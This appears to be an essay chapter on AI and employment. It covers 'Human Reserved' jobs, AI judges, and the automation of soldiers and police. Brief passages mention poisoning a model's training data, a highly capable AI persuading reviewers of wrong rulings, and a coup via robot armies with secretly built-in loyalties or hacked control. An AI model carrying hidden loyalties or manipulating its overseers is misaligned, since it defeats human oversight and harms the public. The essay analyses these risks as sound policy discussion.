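This is strong evidence against a general preference for human products, but weaker evidence about carers or musicians. AI wrote the code for every game, so even the "human" games were partly machine-made, and playing a stranger's game for a minute creates no relationship with its designer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the premium for human work will concentrate where buyers care who is doing it, as happened in painting when cameras took over accurate likenesses and painters began to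 sell a personal vision. Sport is probably the safest case, since people still watch runners although cars are faster. But a few athletes can entertain millions of fans, so sport doesn't employ many people.

Surveys also find resistance to AI in jobs that involve relationships. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI, and 58 percent if AI did the work better and more cheaply. A small group of jobs, including those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good the AI was.

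*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which gives a total of 23,570 ratings. That is about 25 per occupation, so the results for any single job are uncertain. Refusing an AI therapist in a survey also costs nothing, and someone who had to choose between paying $150 an hour for a person and a few cents for a machine might answer differently.

A legal requirement to use human workers can protect a job even if every buyer would prefer the machine, but legislators can repeal it. Korinek and Juelfs think that advanced autonomous vehicles may kill far fewer people than human drivers do, and that it may seem "brutish" to insist on people doing a job worse and at greater cost. If the vehicles are safer, a country that reserved driving for people would be accepting more road deaths to keep those jobs. A requirement to use human workers is more likely to last where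 human judgement is part of what makes a decision legitimate, as many people think it is in a court.

Refusing to hand over power is a different case, because a human can keep the job while AI makes the decisions. In a December 2026 letter to Congress, Gates urged members and their staff to use AI to analyse bills, hearing transcripts and budgets, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'* (2026). A member who always voted as the analysis recommended would keep the seat and the salary but give up much of the power. Each year of good advice from the AI would make checking it seem less necessary. Refusing to hand over power also directly protects few jobs, since Congress has only 535 voting members.

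### Gates's proposal to reserve jobs

Gates wants governments to go beyond these existing protections. He calls the work that society would set aside for people "Human Reserved". The phrase reminded him of nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to because "the loss would be too great" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs*).

Gates gives two reasons for keeping some jobs for people. One is economic, since some workers can't easily change occupations. He writes that you can't tell a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction to go and work in elder care and expect him to find it fulfilling. The other is that some work has a human quality that people should not give up. He thinks a robot could tell a patient about an incurable disease but should not. He also recalls the people who cared for his father, who had Alzheimer's disease.

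These reasons call for protections of different lengths. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates distinguishes jobs that would be reserved for humans permanently from jobs that would be protected temporarily for people who can't realistically start again. The construction worker's protection could end when he retired. Gates' examples of work that suits people better are childcare and jury service, though jury service isn't an occupation. In education and health care, he would let workers use AI but keep a person in charge.

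Even if patients want a person to give them bad news, competition between hospitals may not provide one, because patients often don't make the choice themselves. A hospital or an insurer might send a robot to save money, and a law reserving the job for humans would then give patients what they already wanted. Where buyers themselves would choose the machine, such a law overrides their choice to protect the worker, and needs a stronger justification.

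### Why a reservation holds where a tax fails

Reserving a task for humans affects a firm's choice in the same way as an unlimited tax on machines for that task. A tax would have to be about 161,000 percent to protect a worker who costs $32.30 an hour from a machine that costs 2 cents, and it would have to rise whenever machines got cheaper. A reservation never needs adjusting, because using the machine stays illegal however cheap it gets.

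Reserving a job for humans also removes the limit that cheap machines put on its pay. The most a worker can then earn depends on what buyers will pay and on how many other people want the job. If millions of displaced workers competed for a few reserved occupations, pay in them could still fall a long way.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*, describes the tax as the way to reserve jobs for humans, but Gates's essay treats the tax and the reservation as separate proposals. A firm can pay a tax and automate anyway, which raises revenue. If the job is reserved for humans, the firm must hire a person or leave the task undone, so the government has no automation to tax.

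The buyer bears the cost instead. For 2,000 hours of childcare a year, parents would pay about $64,600 for a person and $40 for the machine. Some would look after the child themselves, and others would buy a robot sold as a toy and use it for childcare. Axios also asks who would decide which jobs qualify, what would stop companies from cheating, and how a country could protect jobs that foreign competitors automate. Foreign competition threatens reserved factory jobs much more than nursery jobs, because nurseries have to be near the children.

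Job protections would be easiest to get around where the law required only that a person be in charge. One carer could supervise a hundred robots and satisfy the rule. A government that wanted to preserve jobs as well as human responsibility would have to limit the number of machines or clients per worker, as many governments already do for children in nurseries.

### The case against freezing jobs

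Leicht and Ball oppose laws that preserve the current mix of jobs, including bans on automating existing occupations, compulsory reviews before layoffs, and job guarantees. They argue that nobody can predict what work people will do alongside advanced AI, and that firms will find out only through many small experiments. A firm has less reason to start a new division if it can't dismiss the staff when the division fails. They point to Europe, where firing a worker costs many times more than in the United States, and to research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others linking strict job protection to less innovation and fewer new firms.

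This argument is good as long as some of the experiments could succeed. If the four premises held, machines would do the new jobs more cheaply too, and the workers released by the law would have no jobs to move to. Leicht and Ball accept that their bet on people might fail and that governments might then need to "pivot hard" towards policies they now reject. The European evidence also concerns protections that cover most of the economy, whereas a narrow rule, such as one requiring a person to deliver a terminal diagnosis, would hardly stop a carmaker from reorganising.

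Gates responds differently to the charge that reserving jobs is inefficient. He says that critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that faster innovation will let us afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. That is reasonable if the reserved jobs are few, but a country that reserved many would give up more of the output that was supposed to pay for them.

Leicht and Ball make one exception to their rule by proposing a temporary subsidy for junior jobs, so that firms keep looking for ways to use young workers. In the simplest version, an employer could deduct half of a new worker's wage from taxable income in the first year, and ten percentage points less in each later year. This would have to be an extra deduction, since firms can already deduct wages.

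For a $50,000 worker, the subsidy would save the firm $5,250 in the first year at the 21 percent corporate rate. With payroll tax, the worker costs $53,825 before the subsidy, and a machine that did the job for less than about $47,000 would still be cheaper. The subsidy could help young people through a period when AI is nearly as expensive as they are, or when firms stop hiring because they overestimate AI. It could not preserve their jobs if AI were far cheaper than they are.

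### Whether to preserve work at all

Both sides of that dispute assume that people should keep working if they can. Korinek and Juelfs ask how a planner who cared equally about everyone's wellbeing and could redistribute money freely would divide work and income. The planner gives everybody the same amount to consume, and assigns work to a person only if the output is worth more than the leisure the person gives up.

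Suppose a day off is worth as much to each person as a tenth of a day's consumption. When everybody consumes $100 a day, anyone who can produce more than $10 a day should work. When machines have raised consumption to $1,000 a day, only people who can produce more than $100 a day should work. The least productive workers stop first because they have, in Korinek and Juelfs's phrase, a "comparative advantage in enjoying leisure". Eventually nobody needs to work. Many welfare systems instead make people with low productivity work for their benefits.

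The result changes if people value work for its own sake. Someone who gets enough meaning or company from a job should keep it even if the output is worthless. Korinek and Juelfs think most workers are not in this position. They cite a Gallup finding that about 85 percent of employees worldwide, and 65 percent in the United States, are not engaged in their work, and infer that a benefit smaller than their wage would fully compensate these people for losing their jobs.

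The games experiment found more attachment than that. About 81 percent of the participants were at least moderately proud of a game they had designed, and 71.5 percent would pay for a personal link to it, although the AI's games sold for more. The participants had chosen to do a short, fairly enjoyable task, so their answers are a poor guide to how people feel about jobs like warehouse work.

For the 55-year-old construction worker, this reasoning favours an income that he can live on whether or not he works, whereas Gates would protect the job. The income looks better if the worker can count on it for life, but the model assumes that he can, because its planner always keeps promises and is never voted out. A worker who doubted that the payments would continue might sensibly prefer the job.

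Korinek and Juelfs allow that governments should encourage work if it makes society more stable or connects people in ways they overlook when deciding whether to work. They expect that in the long run there will be better ways to provide these benefits.

### How many people these jobs could employ

A job can be essential and still support very few people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to switch on the machines every morning. Labour is essential there, but nearly everyone else is competing for work that pays less than the cost of living.

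Judges, police officers and soldiers do far more than press a switch, but there are few of them. The table gives round figures for the mid-2020s and leaves out military reservists and Britain's unpaid magistrates.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and hearing officers | 45,000 (0.03%) | 6,000 (0.02%) |
| Police officers | 800,000 (0.5%) | 170,000 (0.5%) |
| Full-time armed forces | 1.3 million (0.8%) | 140,000 (0.4%) |
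| All three | 2.1 million (1.3%) | 316,000 (0.9%) |
| Everyone in work | 165 million | 34 million |

Even if the United States had twice as many judges, police officers and soldiers, they would make up fewer than 3 in 100 working people. For these jobs to employ half of the workforce, it would need about 38 times as many as now.

Axios reports that Gates could imagine a country reserving at most 40 percent of jobs for people at first, "in a very extreme form". For the United States that is 66 million jobs, of which the three public occupations would supply about 2 million. Nearly all the rest would have to come from work such as care, teaching and health, or from jobs protected only temporarily.

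Etzioni objects that reserving care work for people assumes that somebody is available to do it. The care sector already needs more workers than it can attract. Etzioni cites an official American projection of about 765,000 openings a year for home health and personal care aides through 2034, which is more than a third of all judges, police officers and soldiers combined. Not all of these openings are new jobs, because the same posts, with a median wage of $34,900 a year, keep coming open.

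That objection is strong now and would weaken if AI put millions of people out of work, but many of them would still want better pay. Raising aides' pay to $50,000 would cost about $15 billion a year per million aides.

Nobody has to reserve a job for which buyers willingly pay a person. Nannies, musicians, sports coaches and much of what Restrepo calls accessory work could employ far more people than the courts and the army, provided that customers have money. Suppose people spend a fraction h of all their income on work that other people do. This spending becomes wages, and the workers spend the same fraction of those wages on human work in turn. If N is the total income that people receive from sources other than work, total wages W satisfy W = h × (N + W), which gives:

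W = h × N / (1 − h)

The table applies this to a group of 100 adults in which a full-time job pays $50,000 a year.

| Average income apart from wages | Share spent on human work | Full-time jobs per 100 adults |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 0 |
| $10,000 | 20% | 5 |
| $50,000 | 20% | 25 |
| $50,000 | 40% | 67 |

About 60 of every 100 American adults have a job today, so a strong enough preference for human services could keep most people in work. But people can't create these jobs just by employing each other. In the first row, four fifths of every dollar they spend goes to the owners of machines outside the group, and the spending on human work shrinks to nothing.

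The money therefore has to come from dividends, benefits or savings. An average also doesn't show how the money is distributed. If one person had all of the $5 million in the third row, the other 99 would depend on how many cooks, trainers and musicians that person wanted to hire.

The figures also depend on pay. People with $50,000 of other income might not give up their leisure for a $50,000 job, and if they required $100,000, the same spending would support half as many jobs.

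### Who would pay for them

Governments pay judges, police officers, soldiers and most teachers, and public programmes pay for much of old people's care. Taxation matters to a soldier's job because it provides the wages. If the government has already decided that soldiers should be human, it does not need a tax on machines to keep that job.

The jobs most often named as likely to last would be cheap to keep. Paying the 2.1 million Americans in the table $100,000 each, including benefits, would cost about $215 billion a year. That is less than 5 percent of current federal revenue, though states and cities pay most police officers.

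If governments paid for all 66 million jobs in Gates's 40 percent at $60,000 each, the bill would be about $4 trillion, roughly three quarters of present federal revenue. Taxing the workers' pay at 25 percent would recover only $1 trillion. The other $3 trillion would have to come from taxes on consumption or capital, or from publicly owned shares. An economy ten times as large as today's could cover that $3 trillion with less than 1 percent of its output, but only if the government could collect a share of the income from the machines.

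Leicht and Ball warn that no current budget could pay for even narrow job subsidies, especially once income moves from wages to companies and capital. They propose raising the corporate income tax and making it more uniform, because they don't know whether AI developers, chip makers or the firms that use AI will end up with the profits. Countries that import most of their AI would still have to pay police officers and teachers, but would find it hardest to raise the money.

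## Judges

A tax on AI would do little to keep human judges in their jobs, because a government that taxed the AI in its own courts would mostly be paying itself. Human judges keep their jobs because of the law and because of what people think a court should be.

A judge's work combines three tasks, and a machine could be excellent at one and unfit for another. When a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, the judge finds the facts, such as whether the tenant paid in cash in March. The judge also applies the law, which may excuse some of the rent if the landlord left the heating broken. Finally, the judge exercises public authority by issuing an order that the state will enforce, if necessary by evicting the tenant.

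### Applying the law

The evidence that machines can compete with people is strongest for judging. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and large language models 88 percent.

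Critics of AI in courts had argued that nobody can grade a legal interpretation, because lawyers disagree about the right answer. This experiment avoids the problem because the researchers knew what the parties had signed. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time, though they still beat every human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals look. A real contract may also have a gap because the parties could not agree, and then there is no hidden term to recover.

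In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had read different versions, in which the defendant was more or less sympathetic and the lower court's decision did or did not fit precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it into behaving more like the judges.

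The result for the judges is fragile because there were only thirty-one of them across four versions, or about eight for each. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a follow-up about which state's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent answers and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no such mistakes.

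The main dispute is whether that makes the models better judges. Posner doubts it, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, takes the opposite view, at least for textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written. He imagines a new country in which elected people write the laws and a state-run model called "Judge.AI" applies them. The model would also tell citizens in advance whether a planned action was legal. Someone opening a business would value that highly, and human courts rarely offer it.

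### Finding the facts

None of those experiments tested fact-finding, because each gave its readers a written case. Fact-finding is hard to test, since in most trials nobody learns for certain what happened. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, suggests using recorded testimony from cases where conclusive evidence later turned up. The AI and several experienced judges would see everything except that evidence, and whoever got closest to the truth would win. Volokh thinks good fact-finding software may be much harder to write than software that argues about law. But he points out that people are poor at telling when a witness is lying and at comparing many days of dull testimony.

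AI has biases of its own. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models were less swayed than people by a person's prestige, but more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, which is thinking better of someone because they have been wronged. A bias that appears in every courtroom is easier to detect than the private prejudices of thousands of judges, but it affects every case until someone detects it.

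Some questions, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, are partly about facts and partly about values. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 such questions. The models' answers were usually close to the middle of the human range but varied far less, so twelve jurors may argue about a case on which twelve copies of a model would agree at once. One reason Gates wants to reserve jury service for people may be that juries bring different views of reasonable conduct into court. If that is a jury's purpose, a jury of models would serve it badly even when it reached the usual verdict.

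### Volokh's test

Volokh proposes a blind contest for deciding when to trust an AI judge. An AI and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of retired judges reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the human ones, and the AI is secure against hacking, he would accept it as a judge whether or not it reasons as people do.

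He chooses persuasion as the standard because lawyers disagree about which results are correct, fair or wise. A panel member who finds an opinion persuasive has accepted that its result is right by that member's own standard. To decide a case, the AI would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and then choose the one most likely to persuade.

Volokh's test works well for a machine about as able as a judge. It is much less reliable for the kind of machine that an intelligence explosion might produce, which could argue well enough to persuade the panel of a wrong result. Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders, but all those persuaders were human. Showing the panel an equally able system's best opinion for the other side would help, though the panel might be unable to follow either opinion.

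### Cases that get almost no judge

The advantages of a human judge matter only if the judge has time to consider the case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt collection at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where only 6 percent of defendants respond. When a defendant does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

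Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. The court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of them and reduced the amount in 10 percent. There was another problem in 32 percent, usually a technical error that the creditor should have corrected first. They then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 26 percent faster.

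These errors would also be cheap to reduce without AI. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and at four minutes each they take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. The researchers' assistants needed about 14 minutes a case. At that pace the work would take about 7,000 hours, which would mean two or three more employees for the largest trial court in the United States. Some of the haste that people criticise in human courts results from governments deciding not to pay for more staff.

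Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and a backlog of more than two million cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to test JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

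In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests the judges did not become careless, although poor litigants may be unable to afford to appeal a bad decision. This is a large benefit for a cheap tool, but Pakistan would need at least eleven times as many judges to match European staffing, and a 6 percent gain hardly narrows that gap. The countries with the fewest judges may therefore have the strongest reason to let AI decide small claims by itself.

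### Being heard

Litigants want more than accuracy. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was defined by the chance it gives the people affected to present proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron adds that a legal system shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. If only another person can hear someone in this sense, no improvement in AI would make it a proper judge.

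Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether ordinary people see it that way. Each American participant read one story in which a man was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

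Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of both the algorithm and the human judge, and so did reasoning that people could follow. An algorithm that offered these things could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. The difference in ratings seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that a machine could understand John. If so, public resistance might fade once AI had a well-known record of being right.

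People reading about John had nothing at stake, and someone facing prison might feel differently. But for the debtors in Los Angeles, the realistic alternative to an AI that would listen to them is an attorney who has four minutes.

### Mercy and answering for a decision

A rule that works in most cases will be cruel in a few, and judges can sometimes soften it. The sympathy in Posner and Saran's experiment may be a source of both mercy and favouritism. Volokh lists good looks, friendship with a lawyer and campaign contributions among the things that sway human judges. Judges may also pay less attention to the individual than this defence of them assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions.

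A legislature could instruct an AI judge to take account of hardship, but it would be harder to replace a person who is accountable for the decision. In most legal systems, a human judge gives reasons, higher courts can reverse the decision, and the public can criticise or in extreme cases remove the judge. Posner argues that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its answer. He accepts that this is also true of human judges, but when a case could go either way, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

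This reason would hold even if people were no better at law than AI. Someone has to use the state's power over the tenant, and Posner wants it to be a person other citizens can argue with. The reason is strongest for prison sentences and constitutional questions, and much weaker for a disputed parking fine.

### Whoever controls the system

The choice of model can decide a case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 answers on whether someone should break a contract after receiving a better offer, if they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The models were advising a party, not judging a case, but a court that relied on either one would in effect adopt a theory of contract without any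 vote or precedent.

In a private dispute, the parties could choose the AI judge themselves. Arbel and Hoffman suggest "Choice of Model" clauses, in which a contract names the AI that will interpret it. A criminal defendant has no such choice, and the government that brings the charge would probably also choose, buy and update the AI judge.

Companies could influence the outcome too. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests inevitably shape AI models. Outsiders might also tamper with them. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* cited research by Google scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60.

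Human judges can be corrupt or partisan as well, but a government that wants to control them has to appoint, bribe or frighten them one by one. If every court used the same AI judge, one update could change rulings in all of them overnight. Courts could reduce this danger by using several models from independent suppliers and publishing every change, although whoever chose the suppliers could still influence the rulings.

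The best argument for human judges in a world where machines do everything better is that someone could control the law by controlling AI judges. Worries about mistakes and misunderstanding weaken as AI improves, but this risk grows, because a more capable and more trusted AI judge would be more useful to anyone who wanted that control.

### Rules and practice in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. AI used for office tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, is not classed as high-risk. The Act's preamble says that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble guides how courts read the Act but does not impose a duty by itself. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the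 EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued firmer guidance, telling courts that AI must not decide cases in place of judges however far the technology advances, that its output is only for reference, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. Chinese courts still use AI widely, for example to find similar past cases. *All Rise* (Chesterman, 2022) describes a Chinese "judge" that is an avatar created by computer scientists. It guides people through court procedures but does not decide their cases.

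In the United States, the main obstacle to an AI judge is the Constitution, which has the president nominate federal judges and the Senate confirm them. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require amendments to the federal and state constitutions. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction, in his 2023 report, that "human judges will be around for a while". Human judges can still use AI, and surveys Posner cites suggest that most federal judges already do in some way. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and said so in an opinion. So far, judges do not seem to follow machines blindly. *Man and machine* (2026), a research review, finds that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

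AI may decide cases sooner in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, than in court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI system for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AI proposes an outcome, and a human arbitrator reviews its reasoning. The system had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), although the association expected to extend it to other kinds of case later that year.

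The human reviewer also has a legal purpose. A scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* doubts that American courts would have to enforce an award that no person had approved.

The same technology could reduce the need for judges and arbitrators without replacing any of them. The American Arbitration Association (2026) now sells a simulator that shows one party how an arbitrator might decide its dispute. If both sides could predict the result cheaply and accurately, many would settle.

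### The judge who signs

All of these rules permit a judge to read a decision that AI has drafted and sign it. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls such decisions "simulated judgments". In its model, AI helps to write the opinion, while the judge keeps ultimate control of the reasoning and responsibility for the outcome.

A law that reserves judgeships for people can more easily keep them responsible for rulings than in control of them. Suppose a judge takes ten hours to write an opinion but ten minutes to read and sign one drafted by an AI. The judge could then finish sixty times as many cases, or the state could employ a sixtieth as many judges, with AI doing most of the work in either case.

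Volokh thinks that if judges almost never change the AI's drafts, we may as well promote it from assistant to judge, as a law firm promotes a reliable associate. But judges might leave the drafts alone because they have stopped checking them, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the AI is nearly always right.

A court could find out which it was by occasionally giving its judges drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many they caught, before any judgment took effect. It could also make judges write down a provisional decision before they saw the draft. The Pakistani experiment suggests that training helps too, since trained judges used JudgeGPT more to improve and summarise text and less to write whole passages. These precautions take up some of the time that the AI saves, so the courts with the longest queues would be the most tempted to skip them.

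## Soldiers, police and the power to collect taxes

Tax bills, like eviction orders, work because the state can enforce them. A company pays because officials could otherwise seize its assets, with help from the police or, in the last resort, the army. Who does these jobs therefore affects whether a government can collect the taxes that might replace taxes on wages.

### Why armies might automate early

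A tax on machines would not protect soldiers' jobs any better than judges' jobs. Armies also face stronger pressure to automate than firms do, because automating late could mean losing a war rather than just customers.

Speed adds to the pressure, since a defence that waits for human approval may lose to an attacker that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster, possibly cheaper and free from human limitations. Governments also fear falling behind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the drone war in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, while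 Ukraine expects to build 8 to 10 million this year.

Machines can also do dangerous work in place of soldiers, which matters most to an outnumbered army like Ukraine's. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones. The robots' tasks included clearing mines and firing machine guns (Ryan, 2026, *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*). By August 2026, ground robots were carrying out more than 25,000 missions a month, many of them to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

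Some robots now fight without infantry beside them. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, Noone (2026) describes how drone operators killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying machine guns. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The corps's commander says infantry now do only 10 percent of the tasks they did before aerial drones became a constant threat.

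The robots still struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. When Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, Russian drones defeated the assault (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

People also steer many of these machines by remote control. The deputy commander of the robot unit that Reuters visited is a former infantryman who now works in a command centre, so the army still employs him even though robots have taken over his work at the front. Operators may lose their jobs too, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which gives both sides a reason to build machines that can finish an attack by themselves.

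### Responsibility for killing

A soldier who shoots a prisoner can stand trial, but if a machine chooses the target, the programmer may not have foreseen the situation and the commander may not have known what the machine would do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this an accountability gap, in which nobody bears the appropriate moral responsibility for a wrongful death.

The same work also sets out the opposing case, that frightened or angry soldiers kill civilians and a well-programmed machine might follow the laws of war more consistently. If so, more civilians would die if armies had to use human soldiers. A law could partly close the accountability gap by making the commander answerable for whatever the machine does, as an employer often is for an employee, but it seems unfair to punish someone for a death they could not have foreseen.

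Keeping people involved doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake. In February 2026, an American strike in Iran hit a girls' school that the United States had mistaken for a military target, and killed more than 100 people. The planners had used an AI targeting system, and the US government has not released the findings of its investigation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites research suggesting that time pressure can make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". An officer with only seconds to approve a target has little chance to check it.

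Saving soldiers' lives may also make wars more likely, because voters object less when fewer of their own soldiers die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. A government could then spare its own troops and still cause more deaths overall.

### Rules in late 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

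*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding treaty was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had called in October for treaty negotiations. A treaty without the main military powers would do little to reduce the rivalry that drives automation. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* finds that China and the United States are abandoning earlier initiatives to limit AI in warfare.

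The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes under a four-star commander. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The president can create such a command without a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers that the Pentagon wants may require legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. Without new legislation, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

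American limits on what these weapons may do by themselves are weak. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael has since insisted at a conference on human judgement "at every level", but his remark is not binding. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that only a departmental directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time.

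Rules for police work are also easy to loosen. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to arrest or search anyone solely because of an AI system's output. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revision allows the department's chief AI officer to waive its prohibitions on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

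### The power to refuse

Even dictators need other people to run the government and fight for them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this dependence spreads power through society, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Officials can also leak documents or work slowly. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls such restraints "implicit guardrails" and thinks most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order.

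In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and his troops went in under other officers and fired on civilians. One person's refusal may achieve little, so the public's protection comes from a ruler's uncertainty about how many people will refuse. An army of machines that obeyed one commander would remove that uncertainty.

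Forethought describes several ways someone could gain control of such an army. A head of state could insist that the machines follow presidential orders, with no clear rule for illegal ones. A company executive could build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or an attacker could hack the machines. The army would not have to consist entirely of machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

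The cost would be modest. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $1 an hour, 100,000 robots working day and night would cost about $880 million a year, roughly 0.02% of US federal revenue. This excludes weapons, and today's robots could not do the job.

Machines might also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. An AI trained to obey the law would not fear a court martial, and testers could check its response to thousands of them before anyone armed it. But today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to let weapons overrule officers, especially when the law is unclear.

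Listing in advance every order that should be refused is also hard. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for this kind of disobedience.

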